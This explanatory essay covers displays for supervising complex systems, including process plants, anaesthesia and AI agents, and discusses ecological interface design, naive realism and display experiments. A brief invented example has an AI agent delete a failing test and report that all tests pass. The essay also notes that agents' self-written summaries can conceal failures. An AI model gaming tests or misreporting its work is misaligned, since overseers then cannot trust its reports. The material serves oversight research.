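# Displays for supervising systems too complex to inspect directly

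## What it means to supervise a system through a display

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for an automated system, watches it run and intervenes when needed. Power station operators, pilots flying on autopilot and anaesthetists do this work, and more recently so do people who hand tasks to AI agents. These agents are programs built on language models that plan and carry out many steps by themselves, using tools such as a web browser. The supervisor rarely sees the system itself and relies instead on a display, which may be a gauge, a tone, a drawing on a screen or a written summary. Designers try to make displays quick to grasp, but such a display can still be wrong, and a supervisor with no other source of information may never notice.

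The term "supervisory control" comes from an analogy with managing people. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, point out that a manager gives general directives, and staff turn them into detailed actions and then summarize the results for the manager. A computer can take the place of the staff. In the strict sense, the computer also closes the control loop by reading sensors and correcting the process on its own. In a looser sense, it may only combine data for the screen or expand a short command into many small ones. The supervisor may be unable to tell which is happening, because he or she sees and acts through the computer in both cases.

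Sheridan and Hennessy describe the work as a cycle of five steps: plan, instruct the computer, monitor, intervene, and learn from what happened. Supervisors make small adjustments often while monitoring, but what they learn affects their planning only slowly. A list from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society has six functions because it counts diagnosing a problem separately. Monitoring and diagnosis depend most on the display.

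### Three systems that nobody can look at directly

In a process plant, such as a refinery or a nuclear power station, the important processes happen inside steel equipment, where operators can't see them. A conventional control room gives each sensor its own indicator, so operators have to work out the plant's condition by combining many separate readings. Computer screens can combine some of these readings for them, but operators then have to find the right page of the display. According to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Advanced Information Systems Design* (2000), the display networks of process plants have hundreds or even thousands of pages.

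The way engineers organise a plant can also make it hard to supervise. Sheridan and Hennessy note that a plant's levels of control are only loosely connected, so activity at one level is obscure from another. This is efficient in normal operation but a serious handicap when something goes wrong. In a nuclear plant, automatic safeguards respond to extreme abnormalities, but people must take the follow-up actions and manage the milder failures entirely. People therefore have the most to do when the plant is hardest to understand. *There is more to monitoring a nuclear power plant* describes field research at two plants with different control rooms. Much the same factors made monitoring difficult in both, so the difficulty does not seem to come from one bad layout.

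An anaesthetist sets a ventilator and drug pumps, then watches the patient's heart rate, blood pressure, blood oxygen and exhaled carbon dioxide on a monitor. None of these readings measures consciousness. The patient would ordinarily be the best person to report pain or wakefulness, but cannot speak, and a muscle relaxant may prevent any movement. The anaesthetist therefore has to infer whether the patient is conscious, without a complete theory of how brain activity produces consciousness. The readings are also ambiguous, because the same fall in the blood pressure reading can come from bleeding, too much of a drug or a slipped cuff.

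An AI agent's record is often available to read, but its size makes it hard to follow. According to Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, an overseer would have to follow the agent's written reasoning, the tools it picks, the inputs it gives them, its plans, and its exchanges with other modules. This material is long and dense, arrives quickly, and is scattered across components that can change or disappear. Reading all of it would still not settle why an agent acted as it did. An engineer can print every number inside a language model and be unable to say which of them led it to delete a file. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) says agents' actions are hard to explain because developers train these systems instead of programming them explicitly, and current methods of explanation give only partial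 understanding.

One supervisor cannot review every decision made by a group of agents, so *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats oversight at that scale as a question of which agents deserve scrutiny. It calls for escalation policies, which are rules for when an agent must stop and ask. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) observes that a manager of people can also ask a subordinate whether he sees why something matters, and correct him if he does not, whereas nothing guarantees that talking to an agent will change its underlying dispositions.

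Another difference, probably the most important, is that an agent often writes the summary its supervisor uses to judge it, whereas a tank is measured by a separate gauge. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that such accounts can conceal failures or give reasons that did not lead to the agent's action.

### From the state of the system to a decision

Six steps lie between what is happening in a system and what the supervisor does about it. Each step can fail separately, as these invented cases illustrate.

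1. **State.** The system is in some condition, and designers choose which parts of it to observe. *Failure:* a tank wall corrodes while level, temperature and pressure all stay normal, and no instrument covers the wall.
2. **Measurement.** A sensor or a piece of software turns the state into a signal. *Failure:* a float sticks, and the transmitter goes on sending "60%" while the tank empties.
3. **Mapping to the display.** A rule turns the signal into something a person can perceive. *Failure:* a technician enters the height of a tank half as tall, so the bar on the screen stands at half when the tank is a quarter full.
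4. **Perception.** The supervisor sees, hears or feels the display. *Failure:* a tone drops in pitch while a surgeon is drilling, and the anaesthetist does not hear it.
5. **Judgement.** The supervisor works out what the display means. *Failure:* an agent reports that all tests pass, and the supervisor concludes that the code works, when the agent had removed the test that failed.
6. **Action.** The supervisor intervenes, or decides not to. *Failure:* the stop button halts the agent that coordinates the others, and four of its helpers carry on.

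*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides supervision somewhat differently. In their account, monitoring succeeds only if the right information is available and overseers detect it and interpret it correctly. Intervention also requires that the overseer be able to act and that a workable intervention exist. Their "availability" condition covers the first three steps above.

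Distinguishing those three steps is useful because they can fail in a way that more care by the supervisor may not fix. A supervisor who missed a tone can listen harder next time, but one whose float has stuck sees the same steady 60% that a healthy tank would produce. Regulators have come to treat the chain as a whole for similar reasons. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions* (December 2025) puts instruments, interface and operator in one framework and examines how a fault in the instruments affects the operator.

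### The same tank in three kinds of display

Suppose a tank holds 1,000 litres when full. It now contains 600, with 40 litres a minute flowing in and 52 flowing out. It is losing 12 litres a minute and will be empty in 50 minutes.

| Kind of display | Now (60% full) | 25 minutes later (30% full) | What remains for the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analytic readout | "Level 60%, in 40, out 52" | "Level 30%, in 40, out 52" | Subtract, divide, and find the time left |
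| Sensory display | A steady tone at 440 hertz | The same tone an octave lower, at 220 hertz | Notice the fall and remember what the tone stands for |
| Affective display | A calm face | A frightened face | Find out what the expression refers to |

An *analytic readout* shows separate values, such as inflow and outflow. It is precise, and the operator can see when outflow exceeds inflow, but it is slow to use because the operator must combine the values by reasoning.

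A *sensory display* conveys the system's state through a perceived quality such as shape, pitch or vibration. The tone in the table is an example of sonification, which turns data into non-speech sound that changes with the data. Vickers's *Sonification for Process Monitoring* collects working examples, including Peep, a system that plays recorded natural sounds according to the load on a computer network so that an administrator can hear how busy it is. Sensory displays can also be visual. Ecological interface design is a method of drawing a system's physical and functional limits so that a breach of them is visible. A display designed this way might join the inflow and outflow bars with a line whose slope shows that the tank is losing water.

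An *affective display* presents the state as an expression of feeling or confidence, using a face or a voice, for example. *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* (Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll, 2024) notes that intonation in a machine's voice can convey more or less certainty. Such signals are attractive because people read them without instruction. But someone had to decide at which tank level the face begins to look frightened, and that a falling level is bad at all. If a crew is draining the tank for maintenance, they want the level to fall. An affective display therefore builds part of the judgement in step 5 into the mapping in step 3, where the operator cannot see it being made.

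In practice, displays mix these kinds, and none is inherently more accurate than the others. A stuck float would produce a steady number, a steady tone or a calm face, depending on the display, even as the liquid level changed. In its 2000 guidance, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission warns that designers of displays fitted to human perception have to anticipate what operators need, and that a mistake may leave operators worse off than if they had no such display.

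### Trust and the things people confuse with it

*Trust* is a person's attitude that a system will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they are exposed to loss. *Trustworthiness* is how far the system will actually help. *Reliance* is acting on the system's output or what its display shows. People may rely on a system they do not trust because they have no time to do anything else, or double-check one they do trust out of habit.

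*Calibration* is the match between a person's trust and the system's trustworthiness. Lucas and colleagues, who build on an influential account by Lee and See, use the example of a factory robot. A worker who wrongly believes that the robot will stop before hitting him overtrusts it and may get hurt. A worker who keeps well away from a robot that would stop undertrusts it, and output is lost. Both workers act on what they believe about the robot. Sheridan and Hennessy make the same point about control rooms, where an operator who fails to recognise that a system is trustworthy may spend a lot of time checking its low-level functions.

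The word "trust" is often used for both trust in a system's performance and trust in its reports on that performance. An operator can reasonably doubt a pump but believe its warning light. Trust in the reports depends on *faithfulness*, which is how closely a display follows the state it claims to show. A faithful display is useful even when the pump is unreliable, because the operator can use it to tell when to step in. If the pump is reliable, an unfaithful display may do no harm for years, but the operator learns to believe it in that time.

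*Verification* means checking a display against evidence that the display did not produce. For example, an operator can verify a tank's displayed level by lowering a dipstick into the tank, but not by looking at a second screen fed by the same float. For AI agents, the corresponding distinction is between an action log, which the surrounding software records, and a self-report, which the agent writes. People do not always have time to verify. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers who supervise software agents and found that some took test results as a guarantee that the code was correct. That can be sensible when the tests are good and somebody else wrote them.

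### Measuring whether people can tell right advice from wrong

Reliance by itself is a poor measure of success, because an operator who accepts everything relies heavily and discriminates not at all. Researchers borrow a better measure from signal detection theory. Suppose a system gives advice, some of it right and some wrong, and the operator accepts or rejects each piece. Count right advice accepted as a hit and wrong advice accepted as a false alarm. Then

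d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve: the number of standard deviations from the mean below which that proportion of cases lies.

An operator who accepts 84% of the right advice and 16% of the wrong advice has a d′ of about 2, which is the difference between z(0.84), about 0.99, and z(0.16), about −0.99. The formula is based on a model in which each piece of advice gives the operator an impression of how sound it is, and the operator accepts any advice whose impression is above some cut-off. The impressions follow one bell curve for right advice and another for wrong advice. With a d′ of 2, the curve for right advice is two standard deviations above the curve for wrong advice, and with a d′ of 0 the curves coincide.

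Now suppose somebody gives the system a warmer voice, and the same operator starts accepting 98% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong advice. The operator's ability to tell right advice from wrong is then z(0.98) − z(0.50), or about 2.05. The operator trusts the system far more but is hardly any better at telling when it is wrong, because only the cut-off for accepting advice has moved. Real displays could have this effect too. Lucas and colleagues report that explanations from an AI system can make people more likely to rely on it whether or not it is correct.

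(Gaube and colleagues also treat monitoring as signal detection, but there the overseer is looking for signs of trouble, so wrong advice rejected would be the hit. The relabelling leaves d′ unchanged.)

An operator with a respectable d′ can still feel that they are failing. If 950 of 1,000 pieces of advice are right, an operator who rejects 84% of the bad advice and 16% of the good catches 42 of the 50 bad pieces but also rejects 152 good ones. Nearly four in five rejections are mistakes, and an operator who notices this has an understandable reason to stop rejecting advice.

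### What each kind of evidence can establish

A theory can identify what a display must show for a supervisor to notice a fault, and it can yield testable predictions, but it cannot show that operators at work behave as predicted. An experiment can establish cause, because the experimenter sets the true state and so knows when the display is wrong. Its weakness is realism. Sheridan and Hennessy warn that a rare emergency stops being rare once it is repeated in a simulator, and they cite an estimate that a typical study would need subjects with at least 100 to 400 hours of experience. A survey records what people believe about their own trust and habits, which may contradict what they do, as Sheridan and Hennessy note of operators' descriptions of their work. An accident investigation can prove that a failure is possible and trace the steps from the state of the system to the action taken.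 It is a poor guide to how often the fault occurs, because people seldom investigate the same fault when it does no harm. It also takes a lot of work. One study of nuclear plant failures that Sheridan and Hennessy describe had four major events to analyze and needed nearly 120 hours for each. A log study can count what people and systems did over long periods of ordinary work, but it cannot show what anyone noticed or thought, and if the system under study wrote the log, any errors in how it records its own behavior also affect the count.

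## Theories of why a display can be understood at a glance

An experienced operator can often look at a display and know what state a plant is in without working anything out. Vicente and Rasmussen (1992) argue in *Ecological Interface Design* that designers can make this possible deliberately by depicting the laws that govern the plant. Smallman and St. John (2005) are more suspicious of the feeling of understanding at a glance. They argue in *Naive Realism* that people overestimate how well they see and so ask for displays that serve them badly.

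### Drawing the laws of a plant

Vicente and Rasmussen start from events that nobody foresaw. Operators handle familiar events through practice, and designers provide procedures and automatic controls for the rare events they foresee. Operators have to improvise in unforeseen events, which Vicente and Rasmussen regard as the main cause of life-threatening accidents. An earlier review at Rasmussen's laboratory, covering 29 serious nuclear cases and 100 air accidents, supported this view. Yet designers commonly choose what to display by listing possible events and asking what an operator would need to know to diagnose each one. This method gives no help with events missing from the list.

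The alternative is to start from how the plant behaves when it is working properly. The plant's design and the laws of physics keep its variables in certain relations to one another, called *constraints*. When a fault changes the plant, one or more constraints stop holding. An operator who can see the constraints can therefore see that something is wrong, even if no designer imagined the cause. Since nobody knows in advance which constraint will fail, the display has to show all the constraints that bear on the plant's goals, along with every variable in them.

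### A tank with a leak

Suppose that water flows into a tank at 6 litres a second and out at 4. If none escapes elsewhere, the volume has to grow by the difference:

change in volume = inflow − outflow = 6 − 4 = 2 litres a second

With separate meters for a tank's inflow, outflow and level, the operator subtracts one flow from the other and compares the result with the movement of the level. A designer can instead draw the difference between the flows. For example, the inflow can be a horizontal bar 6 units long above the tank and the outflow a bar 4 units long below it, both starting from the same left edge. A line joining their right-hand ends then leans 2 units to the right at the top, which means the tank should be filling. The line would be vertical if the flows were equal and would lean left if the outflow were larger.

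Now the tank springs a leak of 1 litre a second. The flow meters are on the pipes, so they still read 6 and 4, and the line leans as before. But the volume grows by only 1 litre a second, and after a minute the tank holds 60 litres less than it should. Nobody wrote an alarm for this fault, and the low-level alarm stays off because the level is rising. Both flows are normal, and only the relation between the three readings is wrong. Few people could judge by eye that a level is rising at half the proper speed, so a careful designer would also draw the measured rate of change as a pointer, on the same scale as the lean. The pointer would then be at 1 while the line beside it indicates 2.

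The mismatch does not show what is broken, because the picture is the same if the inflow meter reads 6 while only 5 litres a second come in. A second constraint, on heat, can help distinguish this fault from a leak. Suppose the tank holds 600 litres at 40 °C, the incoming water is at 10 °C, and the tank has a heater. Warming 6 litres a second by 30 degrees takes about 756 kilowatts (6 × 30 × 4.2), so a heater running at that power keeps the temperature steady. A leak does not change the temperature, because the escaping water is as warm as the rest. But if only 5 litres a second are coming in, the heater supplies 126 kilowatts more than needed, and the tank warms by more than 2 degrees within a minute. Even with both constraints, a leak looks the same as an outflow meter that reads 4 when 5 litres a second are leaving.

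Vicente and Rasmussen's own test case, a simulated pair of heated reservoirs named DURESS, is based on the same two balances of mass and energy. Control engineers had already written software that makes such comparisons. It subtracts a model's predictions from the sensor readings and treats the difference as a sign of a fault. Vicente and Rasmussen instead give operators the information to make the comparison and leave them to detect and diagnose faults themselves.

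### Five descriptions of one system

To find the constraints, designers use the *abstraction hierarchy*, which describes the same system at several levels, usually five for a process plant. The method also works for vehicles. *Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control* (van Paassen, Borst and colleagues, 2018) describes a pilot's task of keeping clear of other aircraft at five levels.

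| Level | What it describes | The heated tank | Keeping clear of other aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | What the system is for | Supply enough water at the right temperature | Safety, productivity, efficiency, comfort |
| Abstract function | The flows and laws behind that purpose | Balances of mass and energy | Energy, separation, absolute and relative motion |
| Generalized function | The jobs to be done | Feeding, storing, heating | Lift, thrust, drag, manoeuvring |
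| Physical function | What the parts can do and how they connect | Pump capacity, valve range, heater power | Engine, wings, control surfaces, other traffic |
| Physical form | Where the parts are and what they look like | The inlet valve is on the north wall | Positions of aircraft, terrain and weather |

Going up a level explains why something is there, and going down explains how the system achieves it. This lets a person search without looking at everything. Someone repairing a television can begin with its broad functions, find that the power supply has failed, and then examine only the parts that serve it. An operator who sees the mass balance fail can likewise ignore the heater and go down to the pipes and meters.

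Vicente and Rasmussen cite studies of chess players, programmers and professional repairers who worked in roughly this way, starting with the function of the whole and narrowing down. But they caution that other researchers who reported that experts organise their knowledge in a "functional hierarchy" had rarely defined the term well enough to show that it was the same hierarchy.

A conventional panel shows mostly the lower levels, because those are what sensors measure. *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II* (Vicente and Rasmussen, 1990) illustrates the result with a person who must tie a pair of shoelaces by typing commands to two robot arms. Fifteen gauges show the three coordinates of each lace, each arm and the shoe. Even with all this data, the person would have great trouble noticing that a lace had snapped.

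### Skills, rules and knowledge

The hierarchy determines what to show. To decide how to show it, Vicente and Rasmussen use Rasmussen's account of three ways people control their actions. *Skill-based behaviour* is practised movement that runs without deliberate thought, such as a pianist's playing. *Rule-based behaviour* is recognising a familiar cue and responding in the usual way. *Knowledge-based behaviour* is reasoning from an understanding of how the system works, which people need when habits and rules do not fit the situation.

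An operator at the tank could do all of these in a single shift. He uses skill when he drags a valve control while watching the line swing upright. Later he sees the line lean and closes the inlet a little, because that has always worked. Then he notices that the level does not match the line, and he has to work out where the water is going.

Skills and rules draw on perception, which is quick and takes in many things at once, whereas reasoning goes step by step and strains memory. The two also lead to different errors. Vicente and Rasmussen describe an experiment by the psychologist Egon Brunswik in which people estimated a size either by looking or by calculating. More of those who calculated got the exact answer, but their answers were spread more than ten times as widely. Those who looked were rarely exactly right, but their errors were usually small. That pattern would suit an operator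 whose job is to avoid disasters, although one task about size cannot show that it holds in control rooms.

People also rely on perception when they have little reason to. Erik Hollnagel found that control engineers running a simulated process tended to treat it as if it were physically laid out like the picture on the screen. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein gave people diagrams of possible faults with some categories missing, and both novices and technical experts took too little account of what was left out. In a study of management decisions, people with an incomplete diagram did worse than people with no diagram. Vicente and Rasmussen cite all three findings as reasons to make displays complete and accurate. The findings also suggest how a supervisor can keep trusting a display that omits the most important information.

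Vicente and Rasmussen want an interface that never forces an operator to reason harder than the task requires, but still supports reasoning when the task needs it. They propose a design principle for each kind of behaviour.

To support skill-based behaviour, a display should let operators act directly on the objects on the screen, with a mouse for example, and its small elements should group into larger shapes as small movements combine into larger ones. A musician learns to see a run of notes as one shape and play it as one gesture, and a good display would let an operator do something similar.

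For rule-based behaviour, each constraint should have its own cue, and that cue should always mean the same thing. At Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant that had a partial meltdown in 1979, operators judged how much water was in the cooling system by the level in one vessel, the pressurizer. That rule usually worked, but it failed once the water began to boil and pockets of steam formed. Vicente and Rasmussen argue that the interface should have let operators see directly that the system had reached boiling conditions. Operators who follow such a cue are still following a rule, but it also works in unfamiliar situations because it is based on the physics.

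To support knowledge-based behaviour, the interface should display the abstraction hierarchy, so that operators can trace causes and try out plans on the screen instead of holding the whole network in their heads.

### What makes an interface "ecological"

The word "ecological" comes from the psychologist James Gibson, who argued that people steer by patterns already present in what they see. For example, a driver sees a clear stretch of road ahead and does not need to calculate a stopping distance. Van Paassen and colleagues explain that nuclear control rooms usually had sufficient data, but nobody had organised the data into such a pattern, so the designers of ecological displays set out to make one.

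The name "ecological interface design" has caused trouble. In *Beyond Ecological Interface Design*, Borst, Flach and Ellerbroek (2014) write that attempts to apply the method, many of them their own, had led to usability concerns and misconceptions. They want designers to look beyond the label, and they expect the word "ecological" to become redundant as attention shifts to helping people think productively.

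According to *What does an ‘Ecological Interface’ look like?* (2018), a post by one of the method's developers, ecological interfaces have no characteristic look because the term refers to a process of analysis. The post compares four displays, for a heated-water process, an aircraft's landing path, a patient's risk of heart disease and a military battle, which have no form in common. In each, the background is drawn from the deeper structure of the work, and the detailed data remain visible inside the overall pattern. The heart-disease display, for instance, gives a total risk and also shows how much each clinical value adds to it.

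The developer also rejects the idea that a display should match the way operators already think. Pilots usually think in terms of speed and height, but the landing display shows energy, and most pilots doubted that it would help. The case for it comes from physics. The throttle raises or lowers an aircraft's total energy, which is the sum of its energy of height and energy of motion, and the control column shifts energy between the two. Ignoring drag, this exchange is one for one in energy, but the height gained by losing a given amount of speed depends on how fast the aircraft is flying. Slowing from 100 to 90 metres a second gains about 97 metres, while slowing from 60 to 50 gains only about 56. Speed and height are still a valid description of the same flight, as van Paassen and colleagues point out, but they make the pilot's limits look complicated.

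### Why people prefer displays that serve them worse

Smallman and St. John worked on displays for the U.S. Navy and often met users who preferred realistic three-dimensional scenes but performed worse with them. Designers shared this preference. Pictorial realism, a long-standing principle of display design, recommends that displays resemble what they represent, and improving graphics hardware made this easier. Smallman and St. John attribute the preference to *naive realism*, a misplaced faith in people's ability to get information from realistic displays. This faith rests on three mistaken beliefs about seeing.

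Perception is difficult, but people believe it is easy because it feels instant. They imagine that the eyes take in a scene and replay it on an inner screen. Smallman and St. John recall that in 1967 Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, gave an undergraduate the summer project of programming a computer to see, and the student failed. A realistic picture leaves the viewer's brain with a lot of hidden work. A model aircraft on a screen may look small because it is far away or because it is a small type. Its outline changes both when it turns and when it dives, so the viewer has to separate the two effects, and many types of aircraft look alike. Plain military symbols avoid these problems because they were designed to be easy to tell apart. Smallman and St. John propose caricaturing reality by keeping the features that the task needs, exaggerating them, and dropping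 the rest.

The brain relies on assumptions to interpret what it sees, but people also believe that their perception is *accurate*. For example, the brain assumes that light comes from above, so a shaded bump looks like a hollow when the picture is upside down. Perspective produces a less obvious error. When the distance to a patch of flat ground doubles, its width on the screen shrinks to a half, but its depth shrinks to about a quarter. Smallman and St. John found that people act as if both shrank at the same rate, and so underestimate depths toward the back of a scene. People go through life without discovering this error because it is negligible within arm's reach, where touch corrects it. The remedy is to show users how large their error is likely to be. The warning on a car's side mirror that objects are closer than they appear is inadequate because it doesn't indicate how much closer.

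Finally, people believe that perception is *complete*. They feel that they see everything in front of them, when they take in only a few samples and fill in the rest. In one experiment, a man asked pedestrians for directions. During each conversation, two people carried a door between him and the pedestrian, and a different man took his place behind it. Most of the pedestrians carried on without noticing. A supervisor who believes his perception is complete will think that a live picture of events is enough and that he would notice any change. Smallman and St. John would unobtrusively add what he is likely to miss, such as a running table of important changes. They report that users underrated a tool of this kind and overrated an instant replay, which was more realistic.

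### Where the theories conflict

Vicente and Rasmussen describe perception as effortless, and Smallman and St. John describe it as hard. These views are compatible because the brain does a great deal of work that people do not feel. Ecological displays differ from realistic ones. The sloping line beside the tank depicts a constraint and resembles nothing in the plant. A photorealistic tank with rippling water would be a naively realistic display, and the operator would still have to do the subtraction. People can also put misplaced faith in schematic drawings, as Hollnagel's engineers did when they treated a process as if it were built like its diagram.

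Under both theories, what users say they like counts for little. If the theories are right, the pilots who doubted the energy display and the naval users who wanted miniature ships would have misled designers. Proponents can therefore explain away a user's complaint as habit or illusion, and the only safeguard against this is to measure performance.

The theories conflict over how much a person can take in. Vicente and Rasmussen's argument requires the display to show all the goal-relevant constraints. If people take in only samples of a scene, an operator with forty balances in view may miss the one that fails. Vicente and Rasmussen concede that making information available does not guarantee that anyone attends to it, but this weakens their argument more than they acknowledge. A table of changes would help, but someone has to decide beforehand which changes to include, so it could omit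 events nobody foresaw. Where the laws are known, software can check the constraints themselves, as control engineers do, and show which one has broken. It would catch the leak without anyone having listed leaks, but the operator would then depend on that software as well.

A narrower disagreement concerns accuracy. A reader can compare two lengths on a flat screen fairly well but will misjudge depth in a perspective view, so how accurately a reader perceives a constraint depends on which visual quality shows it. Van Paassen and colleagues describe a display for avoiding mountains that uses a perspective view. It marks the steepest climb that the aircraft can hold, and the pilot checks whether the mark is above the ridge. The pilot only has to compare heights on the screen, not judge how far away the ridge is. Asking pilots to read a safe distance from the same scene would lead to the error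 that Smallman and St. John describe.

### When the designer does not know the laws

Vicente and Rasmussen acknowledge that their method depends on the designer's knowledge. Nobody can build the hierarchy for a system whose constraints are unknown. Sensors also limit the method, because some quantities have no sensor and the sensors that exist are imperfect. If each of the tank's flow meters can be wrong by 0.2 litres a second, the difference between their readings can be wrong by 0.4, so a leak of 0.3 may look like noise.

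A display based on well-understood physics can still mislead. To show pilots how to keep clear of other aircraft, van Paassen and colleagues drew a wedge covering every combination of speed and heading that would bring two aircraft too close. Early versions assumed that an aircraft turns instantly, so a pilot who chose a heading just outside the wedge could complete the turn and still be in conflict. The display marked an unsafe course as safe, and a pilot looking only at the display could not tell. The designers later corrected the wedge to allow for the time spent turning.

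Developers train many AI systems instead of programming them step by step, and these systems have no equivalent of those laws to correct the drawing against. A designer can still display constraints that apply to the software around an AI agent. For example, the money the agent spends should equal the fall in the account balance, and the files it changes should all be in folders it has permission to use. If one of these relations broke, the display would show it, as with the tank. But an agent can satisfy all of these constraints while working on the wrong task, and nobody yet knows of a relation inside the model that reliably holds when the model has understood the task and fails when it has not.

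## Experiments with visual displays

The theory behind ecological displays predicts that they will help people most when something happens that nobody foresaw, and that the benefit will come from showing the plant's constraints rather than from better graphics in general. Experimenters can test both predictions by giving people the same simulated plant with different screens and then introducing a fault.

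### Adding the upper levels to a screen

Ham and Yoon (2001) came close to isolating the cause by changing a screen's content one step at a time. Bijsterbosch (2015) describes their work in a Delft University of Technology thesis, *Sensor Failures in Air Traffic Control Decision-Making*. Ham and Yoon built three displays for the secondary cooling system of a pressurized-water reactor. The simplest showed the equipment and what it does, such as pumping and cooling. The second added the abstract function level, which shows the balances of mass and energy. The third added the links between levels, so an operator could see which equipment served which balance.

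Operators worked more efficiently when they could see the abstract functions, particularly when the task was demanding. Adding the links led to a further significant improvement in performance. The same designers made all three screens, which showed the same system, so better artwork is unlikely to explain the improvements.

Small simulations may make a display seem more effective than it would be in a larger plant, because all the constraints of a small plant fit on one screen. Results from larger systems are therefore stronger evidence. In a petrochemical study that Bijsterbosch also summarizes, Jamieson tested a large group of professional operators. Those using ecological displays finished trials faster, diagnosed faults more accurately and responded to them more effectively than those using the displays then in use.

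Licensed nuclear operators have also tried ecological displays in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole plant and its control room. Compared with a mimic display, which draws the plant as a diagram of its pipes and equipment, the ecological displays gave operators a marked advantage in monitoring for events that nobody had prepared them for. They made no difference on the other kinds of task. Vicente and Rasmussen's theory predicts this pattern. A plant manager who tried both displays on an ordinary shift would therefore probably conclude that the ecological one was not worth buying.

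Borst, Mulder and van Paassen (2010) added functional information to a perspective view of terrain for pilots. This made faulty flaps and engines more obvious and helped pilots understand the terrain better, but it also raised their workload. Bijsterbosch takes this as a hint that operators may do better if they stay actively involved in control. That is possible, but a pilot who is already busy might reasonably want a display that takes less effort to use.

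Vicente and Rasmussen recommend that a display show the system's constraints and let operators act directly on the objects on the screen. A 2021 experiment tested the effect of each feature using a simulated manufacturing system. Every participant supervised production with four interfaces: one with both features, one with neither, one with only the first, and one with only the second. Each feature helped, and the benefits added together, so a designer who can include only one should still improve the display.

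Results are less encouraging when people lose the display. At Delft, one group of students learned to keep simulated aircraft apart with an ecological display, while another group learned from instructions. After the researchers took the display away, the groups performed about equally well. The students who had trained with the display had apparently learned to think about the task differently, since they reasoned more from rules and from knowledge of the problem, and more laboriously.

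### Joining many readings into one picture

A polygon is the simplest way to join several readings into one shape, and designers have built polygon displays for nuclear control rooms. The display plots each reading as a distance from the center along its own spoke, scaled so that the normal value is 1. Eight normal readings form a regular octagon. If one reading falls 20% below normal, its corner moves a fifth of the way toward the center, and the operator can see the dent without reading any numbers.

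The dent marks a departure from a normal *value*, not a broken constraint. Take the leaking tank from the previous section, with 6 litres a second flowing in, 4 flowing out and 1 escaping through the leak. If 6 and 4 are the normal flows and the level is within its usual range, the polygon stays regular despite the leak. If the crew deliberately reduces power, many readings change together and the polygon becomes irregular although nothing is wrong. An ecological display has to join readings according to the laws that connect them, which takes more analysis than arranging them around a circle.

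Burns (2000) used a simulated coal-fired power station with 402 variables to test how tightly a display should integrate its readings. Burns varied whether related readings appeared close together on the screen and whether they appeared at the same time. Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues (2017), in *Supporting fault diagnosis of automated advice in a supervisory air traffic control task*, report that people detected faults fastest with a low level of integration, but diagnosed them fastest and most accurately with the most integrated display. That display contained no additional data and differed in how it related the data to one another.

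The split probably arises because a single abnormal reading stands out when it has its own place, whereas many different faults can disturb a combined picture. Once operators know that something is wrong, the combined picture helps them work out what it is. Slower detection matters less where a good alarm can alert the operator, but it matters a great deal for faults that have no alarm, which are the faults ecological displays are supposed to handle.

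### Systems governed by laws and systems governed by intentions

Bennett and Flach (2019) reviewed the experimental literature in *Thirty-Plus Years of Refinement, Progress, and Potential*. They conclude that ecological displays have been remarkably successful at improving performance in *law-driven* domains, such as process control, where the constraints come from physics. Researchers have rarely tried these displays in *intent-driven* domains, such as information retrieval, where the constraints come from what people want, so there is little evidence either way about whether they work there.

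Bennett and Flach wrote a book about the method, so they are not neutral judges, but their distinction between systems governed by physical laws and systems governed by users' intentions is useful. Water in a tank obeys conservation of mass whatever the operator intends, so a designer who draws the mass balance can rely on it even during faults that nobody imagined. Someone searching an archive has no such law to rely on. If 40 documents out of 1,000 match the search, that number is neither normal nor faulty. Whether the search is going well depends on what the searcher needs, which may change as they read. Displays for this kind of work are also harder to test, because there may be no agreed fault to plant or right answer to score against.

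Many real systems have both physical and intentional constraints. In air traffic control, Bijsterbosch treats the speeds that an aircraft can fly as physical constraints and the rules for keeping aircraft apart as intentional ones. People chose the required gap of 5 nautical miles, but designers can draw it as precisely as a law of motion. Designers can therefore display intentions, but somebody first has to turn them into definite rules. For a person supervising an AI agent, "spend less than $200" would be easy to draw, but "do what the client would have wanted" would be hard to draw because it isn't a definite rule.

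### What people wanted and how they performed

Smallman and St. John base their suspicion of realistic displays on a series of studies for the U.S. Navy, in which they asked people what they expected and then measured their performance. *Naïve Realism* (2011), a later paper with almost the same title as theirs, reports two more such experiments.

| Display | What users expected | What the tests found |
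|---|---|---|
| Miniature three-dimensional ships and aircraft, compared with abstract military symbols | Miniatures would help, and users preferred them | People identified the symbols better |
| Table of recent changes | Less help than it gave | Response times improved by up to 80%, and misses fell to zero |
| High-speed instant replay | It would be useful | People did worse than with no tool |
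| Highly realistic terrain | More realism would improve route planning | Simpler terrain revealed the layout that people needed |

People consistently did better with symbols than with miniatures when naming, memorizing and searching for them. In separate work on perspective views, Smallman and St. John found that people judged relative positions and distances surprisingly badly. The mistake about depth and width behind these errors also appeared in 71% of line drawings by a large sample of psychology students, so it is probably not limited to people who use naval displays.

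The table of changes, which was filled in by software named CHEX, helped people who were otherwise very poor at noticing changes. Other researchers had interrupted people who were monitoring a naval air warfare display and found that they often missed what had changed while they were away. Smallman and St. John confirmed this and found that people could be close to chance at detecting changes on a busy screen even while watching it. People also overestimated their ability to spot changes.

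The 80% figure is the largest improvement, not the average, and Smallman and St. John were evaluating their own tool. The zero misses presumably depended on the software catching every change in the test. An operator who had come to rely on the table could be slower to notice a change it left out.

The instant replay result is more instructive, because human factors specialists had also expected the replay to work. It kept events in their natural order and let people see what they had missed. But the live screen kept changing while they watched, and even at ten times normal speed, replaying five minutes takes half a minute. People replayed events repeatedly, missed new changes and ended up worse off.

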